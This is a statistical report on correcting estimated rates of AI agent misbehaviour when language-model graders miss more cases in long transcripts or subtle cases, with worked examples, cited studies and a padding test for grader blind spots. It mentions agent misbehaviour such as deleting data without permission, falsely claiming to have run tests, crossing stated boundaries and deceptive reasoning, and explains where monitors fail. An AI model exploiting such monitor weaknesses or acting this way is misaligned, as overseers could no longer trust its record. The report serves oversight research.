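# Correcting AI misbehaviour rates when graders miss more in long transcripts and subtle cases

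## What a corrected misbehaviour rate is and what it assumes

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or browse the web, and it works through a task without a person approving each step. Its misbehaviour rate is the share of tasks in which it does something it should not, such as deleting data without permission or claiming to have run a test it never ran. Suppose a company has an agent carry out 10,000 long tasks. Nobody has time to read the records of that many tasks, so a second language model reads them and marks the ones that contain misbehaviour. It marks 108, and the company reports that about 1% of tasks showed misbehaviour.

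That 1% includes any false alarms among the 108 and leaves out every instance of misbehaviour that the second model missed. A corrected misbehaviour rate is meant to correct for both errors. To calculate it, the company measures how often the second model is wrong on a smaller set of records that people have checked carefully, then adjusts the 1% accordingly.

A *transcript* or *run* is the full record of one task, including its messages, tool calls and results. The *grader* is the human reviewer or language model that reads each run and flags those it judges to contain misbehaviour. A *case* is a run that truly contains misbehaviour, whether or not the grader flags it. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of runs without misbehaviour it leaves unflagged. The *apparent rate* is the share of all runs it flags, here 1.08%. Evaluators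 estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set* of runs whose labels they trust. If the company's calibration set holds 100 cases and the grader flags 78, the estimated sensitivity is 0.78. If the set also holds 500 runs without misbehaviour and the grader flags none, the estimated specificity is 1.

All of these figures have to use the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model graders on transaction agents in production, reports a sensitivity of about 0.2 per defect pattern, but its correction formula needed the sensitivity per conversation turn. The formula turned a flagged share of 10% into a corrected rate between 29% and 56%, which the paper offers only as an order of magnitude, partly because of this mismatch.

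### Deriving the correction

Write θ for the true rate, p for the apparent rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. A flag can arise in two ways. Either the run is a case (probability θ) and the grader catches it (probability Se), or the run is not a case (probability 1 − θ) and the grader flags it anyway (probability 1 − Sp). Adding the two gives

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

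θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. For the company's agent, p = 0.0108, Se = 0.78 and Sp = 1, so θ = 0.0108 / 0.78 = 0.0138, or 1.4%. The grader flagged 108 cases and missed about 30, for a total of about 138.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. At 0 the formula breaks down, because the grader would flag the same share of runs whatever the true rate was. Small values are nearly as bad, because dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one language model grade biology answers from two others and found J = 0.38 for one of them and 0.09 for the other, which is low enough to multiply an error elevenfold.

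When misbehaviour is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. In the company's example, lowering specificity from 1 to 0.99 cuts the corrected rate from 1.4% to 0.1%, because false alarms alone would then produce almost all of the 108 flags. At 0.985, the corrected rate is negative. A negative rate means that, sampling noise aside, no true rate could have produced the flagged share with that sensitivity and specificity. This happens in practice when calibration labels are scarce. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, three of the four corrected figures were below zero. When a grader flags nothing, the formula has nothing to rescale. It returns zero or less for one dataset in *Catching One in Five* that had no flags, even though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

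The correction can also lower a rate. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 30 security-testing tasks that an agent could complete only by crossing a boundary stated in its instructions. A script confirmed violations in 227 of 1,440 runs, and a language-model grader read the other 1,213 and flagged 331. An expert who could not see the grader's verdicts labelled 100 of these 1,213 runs. The grader had caught all 36 violations the expert found, but it had also flagged some runs without violations, which put its specificity at 0.905. For Claude Opus 4.8, the script confirmed violations in 9.4% of runs and the grader flagged 22.7% of the rest. The correction lowers that 22.7% to (0.227 + 0.905 − 1) / 0.905 = 14.6%, and the model's total violation rate falls from 30.0% to 22.6%.

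### From disease screening to language-model graders

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to help doctors estimate how common a disease was from an imperfect test. They showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of sick people. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 225 pregnant women in an East African survey who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, which gives a corrected prevalence of 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that error comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people.

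That standard error uses a variance formula from the 1978 paper, which already allowed for sensitivity and specificity being estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first released in November 2025. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies their estimator as the classical one. They were addressing a poor but common practice, in which evaluators reported the share of answers that a model judged correct with no correction and no interval.

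Their positive label is a correct answer where this report's is misbehaviour, but the formulas carry over unchanged. With n graded runs, m₁ cases in the calibration set and m₀ runs without misbehaviour, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The first term in the square brackets is the uncertainty from grading a finite number of runs. The other two come from the calibration set, and grading more runs doesn't shrink them. To compute the interval, Lee and colleagues use an adjustment from a 2014 veterinary-statistics paper by Lang and Reiczigel. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the main count. Without it, 500 correct verdicts out of 500 would count as proof that the grader never raises a false alarm.

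Allowing for uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity widens the interval around the company's 1.4% from 1.1%–1.6% to about 0.6%–1.8%, given a calibration set of 100 cases and 500 other runs. Roughly three quarters of the variance behind the wider interval comes from the specificity, even though that figure looked perfect. Lee and colleagues therefore divide their labels unevenly. They start with a pilot of about ten examples of each true label, then use a rule to allocate the remaining labelling budget so that the interval is as short as possible.

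Lee and colleagues tested the method by simulation, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 graded items and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each true rate, their 95% interval contained the truth close to 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected share almost never did except at a few true rates. They also tested it on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using a random tenth of the votes for calibration. There the interval contained the truth between 95% and 99% of the time for six models. These results are good evidence that the arithmetic works, but little evidence that a grader's error rates carry over from one body of material to another, because a random split gives both parts the same mixture of easy and hard items. An evaluator who calibrates on last year's transcripts, or on short ones, can't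 count on having the same mixture. Correction also isn't always worth the effort. On Chatbot Arena, none of the judges tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a plain average of the same number of human labels.

### The constant-error assumption

A single sensitivity figure describes every case if, given the true label, nothing else about the run changes the grader's verdict. A case in a twenty-step transcript would then have the same chance of being flagged, 0.78, as a case in a two-thousand-step transcript. Lee and colleagues require the probability of each verdict, given the true label, to be the same in the calibration set as in the runs being corrected. They claim that the correction is then valid even when the calibration set contains a very different share of cases. Epidemiologists set the same condition. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation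 study of pandemic surveillance, calls the estimator unbiased in large samples "under constant test characteristics".

Lee and colleagues justify the equality by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt on both sets. This is a weak defence, because the same judge with the same prompt can still do better on some material than on other material. Lee and colleagues themselves list response length, style and prompt type as factors that could break the equality. In Fiedler's biology result, for example, J changed by a factor of four when the model under evaluation changed, although the judge and the subject stayed the same.

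The correction does not strictly require constant error rates. If sensitivity varies from case to case, the Se in the formula is the average over the cases among the runs being counted, while the calibration set supplies the average over its own cases. The two averages agree if sensitivity is constant or if both sets have the same *case mix*, meaning the same proportions of short and long, obvious and subtle, and easy and hard cases. If sensitivity varies and the case mix differs, the corrected rate can be wrong.

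Epidemiologists call this kind of error *differential misclassification* when its probability depends on some variable other than the true label. They often worry about it when comparing two groups, since a test that misses more disease among smokers than among non-smokers will distort the difference between them. Edwards and colleagues also describe misclassification as "differential by a covariate", meaning any measured feature of the people in the study, and require sensitivity and specificity to vary with that feature. This report uses the term in that wider sense, for grading error that depends on transcript length, the subtlety of the misbehaviour or the difficulty of the domain, even when there is only one agent and one rate to estimate. The variable always needs to be named, because a grader's error can be differential by length but not by domain.

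A grader may miss one bad action among five hundred tool calls that it would have caught among five. It may also miss a deviation that resembles ordinary work but catch an openly destructive command. In a difficult domain, it may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong step. These effects are plausible, but whether real graders show them has to be measured.

Few studies that use the correction say plainly that they depend on the assumption, but *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) does. The study measured how often two reviewers of the same paper make the same criticism, using human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.4 judged which of 65,704 pairs of criticisms were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs with human labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar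 ones (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers then corrected every raw percentage with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Their appendix says that the correction assumes both figures are constant across all 65,704 pairs. More than half of those pairs consist of two human criticisms, but the calibration set contained no pairs of this kind. The researchers call it "a plausible but untested assumption" that the error rates carry over to them.

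The corrected figures depend heavily on the grader's specificity. The paper's corrected overlap rate is 3.4% for criticisms by two different human reviewers and 20.9% for those by two different AI models. This gap supports one of its main findings, that AI reviewers repeat one another far more than humans do. The corrected 3.4% corresponds to a raw 6%. If GPT-5.4's specificity on human pairs were 0.94 instead of 0.968, false alarms would account for nearly all of that 6%, and the corrected figure would be close to zero. The gap between AI and human reviewers would then be wider, so the finding would still hold, but the paper's "roughly six times" would be wrong.

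Caldwell and colleagues checked whether their grader's error rates carried over from one set of runs to another, and their numbers changed as a result. The grader's specificity was 0.905 in their audit of 100 runs but 0.654 on an earlier set of 100, which five annotators had labelled. With the lower figure, the correction would have returned a negative rate for six of the eight models. Small numbers may explain part of the gap, since only 26 runs in the earlier set were free of violations. But eight of the grader's nine false alarms in that set were on runs that the annotators disagreed about, so a set with more borderline runs will make the same grader look worse. Even after the audit, they warn that the grader's errors may vary with task family, type of violation, the model under test or transcript length.

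*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to 300 target items, using error rates from a separate audit of 288 rows. The resulting interval for the difference between two systems included zero. According to the paper, a larger audit would narrow that interval, but the correction would still assume that the grader errs on the target items as it did on the audited ones.

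## Calculating the error that one averaged sensitivity causes

The company with 10,000 runs and 108 flags corrected its misbehaviour rate to 1.4%. Suppose that its calibration set had a different mix of cases from the 10,000 runs, and that we know whether the AI misbehaved in each run.

All of the company's transcripts are longer than a typical chatbot conversation, but some are much longer than others. Here, "short" means the shortest 70% and "long" means the other 30%. The agent misbehaves in 1% of short transcripts and 5% of long ones, where it has more chances to go wrong. The grader flags 90% of the short transcripts that contain misbehaviour and 30% of the long ones that do. It raises no false alarms, so its specificity is 1. These numbers are made up, and the two sensitivities are far apart so that the effect is easy to see.

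| | Runs | Cases | Cases flagged | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7,000 | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| Long | 3,000 | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| All | 10,000 | 220 | 108 | 112 |

The true rate is 2.2%, about twice the apparent rate of 1.08%. The grader missed 112 cases, and the company's correction allowed for only about 30.

The error comes from the mix of calibration cases, not the arithmetic. The company took 80 of its 100 cases from short transcripts and 20 from long ones, perhaps because short transcripts are cheaper to label. The grader flagged 72 of the 80 and 6 of the 20, or 78 in all. The 95% interval around the resulting 1.4% runs from about 0.6% to 1.8% and excludes the true rate. It accounts for random variation in which 100 cases were picked, but not for picking short and long transcripts in the wrong proportions. More labels in the same 80:20 split would only narrow the interval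 around 1.4%.

### Which average recovers the true rate

The same grader and the same 108 flags can produce a corrected rate almost anywhere between 1.2% and 3.6%, depending on which cases the company used for calibration.

| Calibration cases | Sensitivity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| All short | 0.90 | 1.2% |
| 80% short | 0.78 | 1.4% |
| 50% short | 0.60 | 1.8% |
| 32% short, as in the 10,000 runs | 0.49 | 2.2% |
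| All long | 0.30 | 3.6% |

Averaging the two sensitivities by share of runs gives 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.72 and a corrected rate of 1.5%, which is still too low. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that graders catch, and long transcripts make up 30% of the runs but 68% of the cases. The average therefore has to be weighted by true cases, which gives (70 × 0.90 + 150 × 0.30) / 220 = 0.49 and the correct rate of 2.2%.

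The gap between the two averages has a simple form. Let group g have a share w_g of the runs, a true rate θ_g and a sensitivity Se_g. The sensitivity that the correction needs, Se*, is the number of flagged cases divided by the number of cases:

Se* = Σ w_g θ_g Se_g / Σ w_g θ_g

The denominator is the overall rate θ. The numerator is the average over runs of the product of true rate and sensitivity, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Therefore

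Se* = mean(Se) + Cov(θ, Se) / θ

where the mean and the covariance are both taken over runs. The covariance is negative when the grader does worst where misbehaviour is most common. In the company's case it is −0.00504, and dividing by 0.022 gives −0.23, which takes 0.72 down to 0.49.

If the agent misbehaved equally often in short and long runs, the covariance would be zero, and weighting sensitivity by share of runs would cause no error, however many cases the grader missed in long transcripts. The covariance can also be positive. For example, a developer might tune a grader on the one domain where its agent is known to misbehave, which would make the grader most sensitive where misbehaviour is most common. Weighting by share of runs would then make the average sensitivity too low and the corrected rate too high.

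An evaluator cannot calculate Se* from the two sensitivities alone. Se* also depends on the weights, which are the numbers of cases in each group, and an evaluator that knew those would not need a correction. It can instead collect calibration cases with the same mix as the cases it is counting. The unweighted sensitivity on these calibration cases then estimates Se*, even if nobody knows the mix.

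With specificity at 1, the corrected rate equals the true rate multiplied by Se*/Se_cal, where Se_cal is the calibration sensitivity. Here the ratio is 0.49/0.78, so the company reports 63% of the true rate. Both sensitivities are weighted averages of the same group sensitivities, so their ratio can't fall below the lowest group sensitivity divided by the highest, or rise above the inverse. For this grader the limits are one third and three. If a grader's sensitivity ranged only from 0.6 to 0.9, a mismatch in case mix could make the corrected rate at most a third lower than the true rate.

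Medical testing suggests that the error usually makes the corrected rate too low. Researchers often validate a test on patients who are clearly ill and then use it on a population with many mild cases, a problem that epidemiologists call spectrum bias. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), on using antibody tests to measure how many people have had Covid-19, notes that this bias can lead researchers to overestimate sensitivity and so underestimate how many people were infected. A calibration set of short transcripts or flagrant misbehaviour would have the same effect on an agent's corrected rate.

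### When false alarms vary as well

Real graders raise false alarms, and these may also depend on length. Let Sp* be the average specificity over the runs without misbehaviour that are being counted, and let Sp_cal be the figure from the calibration set. The apparent rate is then θ·Se* + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp*). Putting that through the correction with the calibration figures and subtracting θ leaves the error:

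corrected rate − θ = [ θ(Se* − Se_cal) − (1 − θ)(Sp* − Sp_cal) ] / J_cal

J_cal is Youden's J in the calibration set. For the company, the second term is zero and the first is 0.022 × (0.49 − 0.78) / 0.78, or −0.8 percentage points, which is the change from 2.2% to 1.4%.

The weights θ and 1 − θ are very unequal when misbehaviour is rare. At a true rate of 2.2%, a specificity that is off by one point causes as much error as a sensitivity that is off by 44 points. The two errors can also cancel. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of the long runs that contain no misbehaviour, which is 57 runs, but the company measured specificity on short runs and found it perfect. The grader now flags 165 runs, or 1.65% of all runs. Dividing by 0.78 gives 2.1%, which is close to the true rate even though the sensitivity and specificity are both wrong. If the company then fixed the false alarms, its corrected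 rate would drop back to 1.4% with no change in the agent.

### Applying an overall average to a subgroup

Even the correct average sensitivity gives wrong rates for the separate groups. Suppose the company knows that this average is 0.49 and uses it to correct the rates for short and long runs. The grader flagged 0.9% of short runs and 1.5% of long ones, so the corrected rates are 1.8% and 3.1%. The true rates are 1% and 5%. The errors cancel in the total, but a reader of the breakdown would think that long runs were less than twice as risky as short ones, when they are five times as risky.

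Matching the case mix therefore keeps the overall rate accurate, but the rate is still wrong for any subgroup where graders' sensitivity differs from the average.

Kim and colleagues took this risk with their pairs of human criticisms, which were missing from the calibration set. To compute confidence intervals, they resampled the papers 10,000 times and each time redrew the two error rates at random around the calibration values. The intervals therefore account for the random error from labelling a small calibration set, but not for the possibility that the grader's accuracy on human pairs differs from its accuracy on the calibration set.

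### Does the correction survive distribution shift?

Lee and colleagues claim in their abstract that the corrected estimate "remains unbiased under distribution shift between the test and calibration datasets". An evaluator who read only the abstract might think it safe to reuse last year's calibration set on this year's transcripts.

The claim is true of one kind of shift, in which only the share of correct answers changes. In their simulation, half the answers being evaluated were correct, while the share of correct answers in the calibration set ranged from a quarter to three quarters. The simulation gave the judge the same chance of accepting a correct answer, and of rejecting an incorrect one, in both sets. Of the five estimators they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased throughout. This is useful when misbehaviour is rare, because calibration sets usually contain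 a far larger share of cases than real traffic does. A sixth of the company's 600 calibration runs are cases, against 2.2% of its 10,000 runs, and this difference alone does not bias the correction.

The condition for this is that the verdict depends only on the true label, and length breaks it as follows. The chance that the grader flags a case is

Pr(flag | case) = Σ Pr(length | case) × Pr(flag | case, length)

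Using the same grader and prompt on both sets can hold the second factor steady, but it doesn't affect the first, which depends on whose transcripts went into the set. The company's grader catches short cases at the same rate in the calibration set as among the 10,000 runs, and the same is true of long cases, yet its overall sensitivity is 0.78 in one set and 0.49 in the other.

The share of runs that are cases and the composition of those cases can shift independently. If exactly 2.2% of the runs in the company's calibration set are cases, the share has not shifted, but the corrected rate is 1.2% if every case comes from a short transcript. If half the runs are cases and 32% of those cases are short, the corrected rate is 2.2%, even though the share of cases is far off. The error depends on the composition of the cases, which the simulation never varied. Lee and colleagues propose in their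 conference poster to correct each length group separately when length affects the judge, but the abstract makes the broader claim without that condition.

### Comparing two models

Evaluators often care less about the rate itself than about which of two agents misbehaves less. A shared error does not change that comparison if the grader is equally accurate on both agents, because the correction then rescales both rates in the same way.

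Suppose instead that models A and B both misbehave in 2% of runs, whatever the length, but 90% of A's transcripts are short and only 40% of B's are, perhaps because B takes more steps to finish the same task. The grader's average sensitivity is 0.84 on A's cases and 0.54 on B's, so it flags 1.68% of A's runs and 1.08% of B's. Dividing both rates by the company's averaged sensitivity of 0.78 gives 2.15% for A and 1.38% for B. B's estimated rate is about a third lower than A's only because more of its transcripts are long.

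Dividing both apparent rates by 0.78 does not change their ratio, so the correction does not help this comparison. More data would not help either. With 10,000 runs of each model, the gap is already more than three times its standard error, so a significance test would support the conclusion that B is safer, and a larger evaluation would support it more strongly.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a company is deciding whether to release an updated support agent and the judge marks successful answers instead of misbehaviour. On the old version, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The new version truly succeeds on 65% of tasks, two percentage points more than the old one. If the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on the new version, the measured change is 0.85 × 2.0 − 3 × 0.65 = −0.25 points, so a real improvement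 looks like a small decline. A three-point drop is enough to hide the improvement because successes are common. For misbehaviour at 2%, the same drop would lower the flagged share by only 0.06 points, and it would take a drop on the scale of A and B to mislead.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* gives the general rule for uncorrected rates. Each side's net error is its false alarms minus its misses, both as shares of all items, and the reported difference is off by the difference between the two net errors. The grader misses misbehaviour in 0.32% of A's runs and 0.92% of B's, which accounts for the whole 0.60-point gap between their uncorrected rates.

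The paper also gives a real example, in which six language models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. One follow-up prompt neutrally asked the model to reconsider, and another expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. By the scorer's count, the second prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. A separate language model that labelled the same 300 pairs of answers found an increase of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer had done very well on a balanced audit of 288 answers, with an F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right) of 0.916. In that audit its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts, although with 48 answers per prompt the differences could be due to chance. The reference labels came from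 language models, not people, so the seven-point overstatement is relative to another fallible grader.

A quick check on any published comparison is to calculate how much the monitor's sensitivity would have to differ between the models to account for the whole gap. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses from its o3 model and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking, using a monitor with a single sensitivity of 0.84. If these are the shares that the monitor flagged, and if false alarms made up the same fraction of the flags for both models, the gap would disappear only if the monitor's sensitivity on GPT-5-thinking were 44% of its sensitivity on o3, for instance 0.37 against 0.84. A smaller difference would shrink the improvement without reversing it. B's advantage over A would disappear with a much smaller difference in sensitivity, 0.54 against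 0.84.

### Comparing one agent with its earlier self

A and B could also be one agent at two dates. Suppose its tasks have grown longer, so the share of long transcripts has risen from 10% to 60%, but it still misbehaves in 2% of runs. The corrected rate falls from 2.15% to 1.38%. A plot of that rate over time would appear to show steady improvement, of about 0.15 points for every ten-point rise in the share of long transcripts.

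The corrected rate could fall even while the agent gets worse. The true rate would have to rise from 2% to more than 3.1% before the corrected rate rose above its old level. If long runs are riskier, lengthening tasks will raise the true rate, but most of that rise will be missing from the corrected rate. With the company's original rates of 1% for short runs and 5% for long ones, doubling the share of long runs from 30% to 60% raises the true rate from 2.2% to 3.4%, but the corrected rate only from 1.4% to 1.6%.

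The way people collect labels makes this mistake likely. Lee and colleagues point out that human annotation is expensive, so evaluators collect a calibration set in advance and don't update it as new data arrive. A sensitivity of 0.78 measured on that set still reflects the old mix of transcripts after the agent has started producing a different one.

### Fiedler's evidence from graded exam answers

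The examples so far use invented sensitivities. Fiedler measured the errors that arise when evaluators calibrate a judge on one model's answers and apply that calibration to another's. The judges graded whether answers were correct, not whether an agent misbehaved, and the models got between about 30% and 77% of questions right. The same mechanism applies to rare misbehaviour, but the sizes of the errors can't be carried over from this study.

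Fiedler's two diagnostics are J for each model and ΔJ, the difference in J between the two models. Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracy differed by five points, with sensitivity equal to specificity. With ΔJ fixed at 0.05, the 95% interval from a shared correction contained the true gap less than 95% of the time even at moderate J, and less often still as J fell. Fiedler then held the first model's J at 0.3 and raised ΔJ from zero to 0.3. By ΔJ = 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than no correction.

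A small J makes the error larger because the shared correction divides the difference between the two flagged shares by J. If the judge treats the two models differently, the resulting discrepancy is divided by J along with the real difference, which multiplies it by 1.3 at the company's J of 0.78 and by 3.3 at a J of 0.3. Changing the estimator to PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem. PPI++ starts from the average of the trusted labels and refines it with the judge's verdicts. Fiedler also tested this method and proved that it becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction when it has to use labels from another model.

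For real data, Fiedler used four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, to simulate having labels for an established model but none for a new one. The gaps below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

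| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | ΔJ (95% interval) | True gap | Raw gap | Gap after shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
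| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.07) | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.03) | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.04) | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.05) | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

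In all eight rows, the shared correction gives an estimate further from the true gap than the raw judge scores do. The error is largest in biology, where Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points, but the shared correction with Mistral Large as judge put it 33 points behind, with an interval from −49 to −19. Because that interval excludes zero, an evaluator would have confidently reported the wrong model as better.

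Most of that reversal comes from sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and its specificity was poor for both, at 40% and 35%. With these figures, the bias formula predicts that the shared correction will understate Gemma 3's accuracy by about 46 points. The actual error was 52 points, with an estimate of 24.4% against a true accuracy of 76.6%. Fiedler did the same calculation for Mistral Large on maths, which accounted for 5.4 of the 7.3 points of error.

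Calibrating separately on each model removed the confident wrong answer in biology, but left a uselessly wide interval, from −64 to +53 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also found that judges' error rates varied a lot from one pair of models to another, and that the Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be informative. PPI++ with labels for both models did better in Fiedler's biology test, where it got the direction right under both judges, but its estimates of +14.9 and +13.7 were about three times too large.

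Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for every model, and ΔJ with an interval, before they share calibration between models. An interval for ΔJ that excludes zero is a good reason not to share, but one that includes zero gives only weak reassurance, as Fiedler acknowledges. The interval includes zero in six of the eight rows, including engineering under Mistral Large, where the shared correction turned a gap of 1.2 points into one of 20.8. The judge there was 5.5 points more sensitive on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's and 15.9 points less specific. J adds sensitivity and specificity, so the two differences partly offset each other in ΔJ. They enter the bias formula with opposite signs, so both inflated Gemma 3's score. Evaluators would do better to report the two differences separately, especially for rare misbehaviour, where the formula gives nearly all the weight to specificity.

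The same comparison works for two transcript lengths as for two models. The company's grader has a J of 0.90 on short runs and 0.30 on long ones. In the 100 calibration cases, it caught 72 of 80 short cases and 6 of 20 long ones, a difference of 0.60 with an interval from about 0.39 to 0.81. The company could have found the problem without new labels, using only the lengths of these transcripts. A smaller gap would be harder to detect. If the grader caught 75% of long cases instead of 30%, a calibration set of this size would usually give an interval that included zero, but the error would also be small, with a corrected rate of 2.0% against a true rate of 2.2%.

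## Testing whether a grader misses more in long transcripts

The company's grader caught far fewer of the long cases in its calibration set than of the short ones. Length may be the cause, but long runs may also contain subtler misbehaviour or come from harder tasks. A padding test can separate these explanations. The company takes the 80 short cases, adds harmless material from other transcripts around each one until it is as long as a long run, and runs the grader again with the same prompt and flagging threshold. The misbehaviour has not changed, so a drop in the share flagged must come from the added material.

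Short runs without misbehaviour need the same treatment, because a grader that flags more of everything as transcripts grow may keep its sensitivity while its verdicts become uninformative. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a small language model only the request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the model flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It had not detected the faults, since it saw the same text for the clean runs and flagged those just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies. This difference is Youden's J on matched pairs, and it is zero for these faults.

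When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. To bring that upper limit below 1%, an evaluator needs about 370 clean runs at each length with no false alarms. The extra runs are worthwhile when misbehaviour is rare, because the corrected rate then depends heavily on specificity.

Grading the same cases at both lengths saves labels. An evaluator who compares separate sets of short and long cases needs about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80. With a short and a padded version of every case, about 80 cases are enough, provided that the grader hardly ever catches misbehaviour in the padded version that it missed in the short one. The evaluator should also check that the whole transcript reaches the grader. If the software cuts off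 text beyond the grader's input limit, the grader will miss any misbehaviour there.

The choice of padding affects the result. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 language models on finding one planted sentence in documents of growing length, keeping the sentence and the question fixed. Performance fell as the documents grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar to the sentence. Sentences on the same topic that did not answer the question also lowered performance more in longer documents. Padding a coding transcript with unrelated prose would therefore probably make the test too easy, and clean runs by the same agent on similar tasks are a better choice.

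### Comparing transcripts of different natural lengths

Without padding, an evaluator can only compare runs that happened to be short with runs that happened to be long. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, report such a comparison for three language-model judges on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third and 18% to 48% in the longest. These figures measure sensitivity to success, not to misbehaviour, and come from an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues did not rerun. They say the figures don't show that length alone causes the drop. They have preregistered a paired test of length but have not run it.

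Longer transcripts tend to differ from shorter ones in other ways, including outcome and task difficulty. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent runs from four sources, with 8,509 steps labelled by people. In three of the four sources, failed runs were longer than successful ones. On GAIA, a set of research questions, failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful runs 4.0. Harder tasks also took more steps. So if a grader does badly on the longest third of such a collection, the cause may be harder tasks rather than length.

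To correct a rate, though, the company needs the grader's sensitivity on real long cases, whatever causes the misses. The padding test helps predict whether that sensitivity will stay the same. If the grader still catches 90% of the padded short cases, it must be missing the real long cases for some other reason, such as subtler misbehaviour, and cutting transcripts into shorter pieces will not help much. If it catches only 30%, length is enough to explain the misses, and the company should expect the grader's sensitivity to change again when the agent takes on longer tasks.

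### Four ways in which transcripts get longer

A long transcript may contain more harmless material and more separate deviations than a short one. The misbehaviour may also be in a different place, and the pieces of evidence for it may be further apart. A good test varies only one of these differences at a time.

Padding added only at the front leaves the misbehaviour near the end of the transcript, where the grader has just read it, while padding on both sides moves it to the middle. To vary the distance between pieces of evidence, the evaluator inserts padding between two that only count as misbehaviour together, such as a user's instruction not to touch a folder and the command that deletes the folder. A grader might recognise the command at any position and still miss the misbehaviour because it fails to connect the command to the instruction.

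A grader is more likely to flag a run that contains more deviations. If a long run contains three and the grader catches each independently with probability 0.3, it flags the run with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If the same grader catches a lone deviation in a short run 60% of the time, its sensitivity per run rises slightly with length, from 60% to 66%, even though its chance of catching any one deviation halves.

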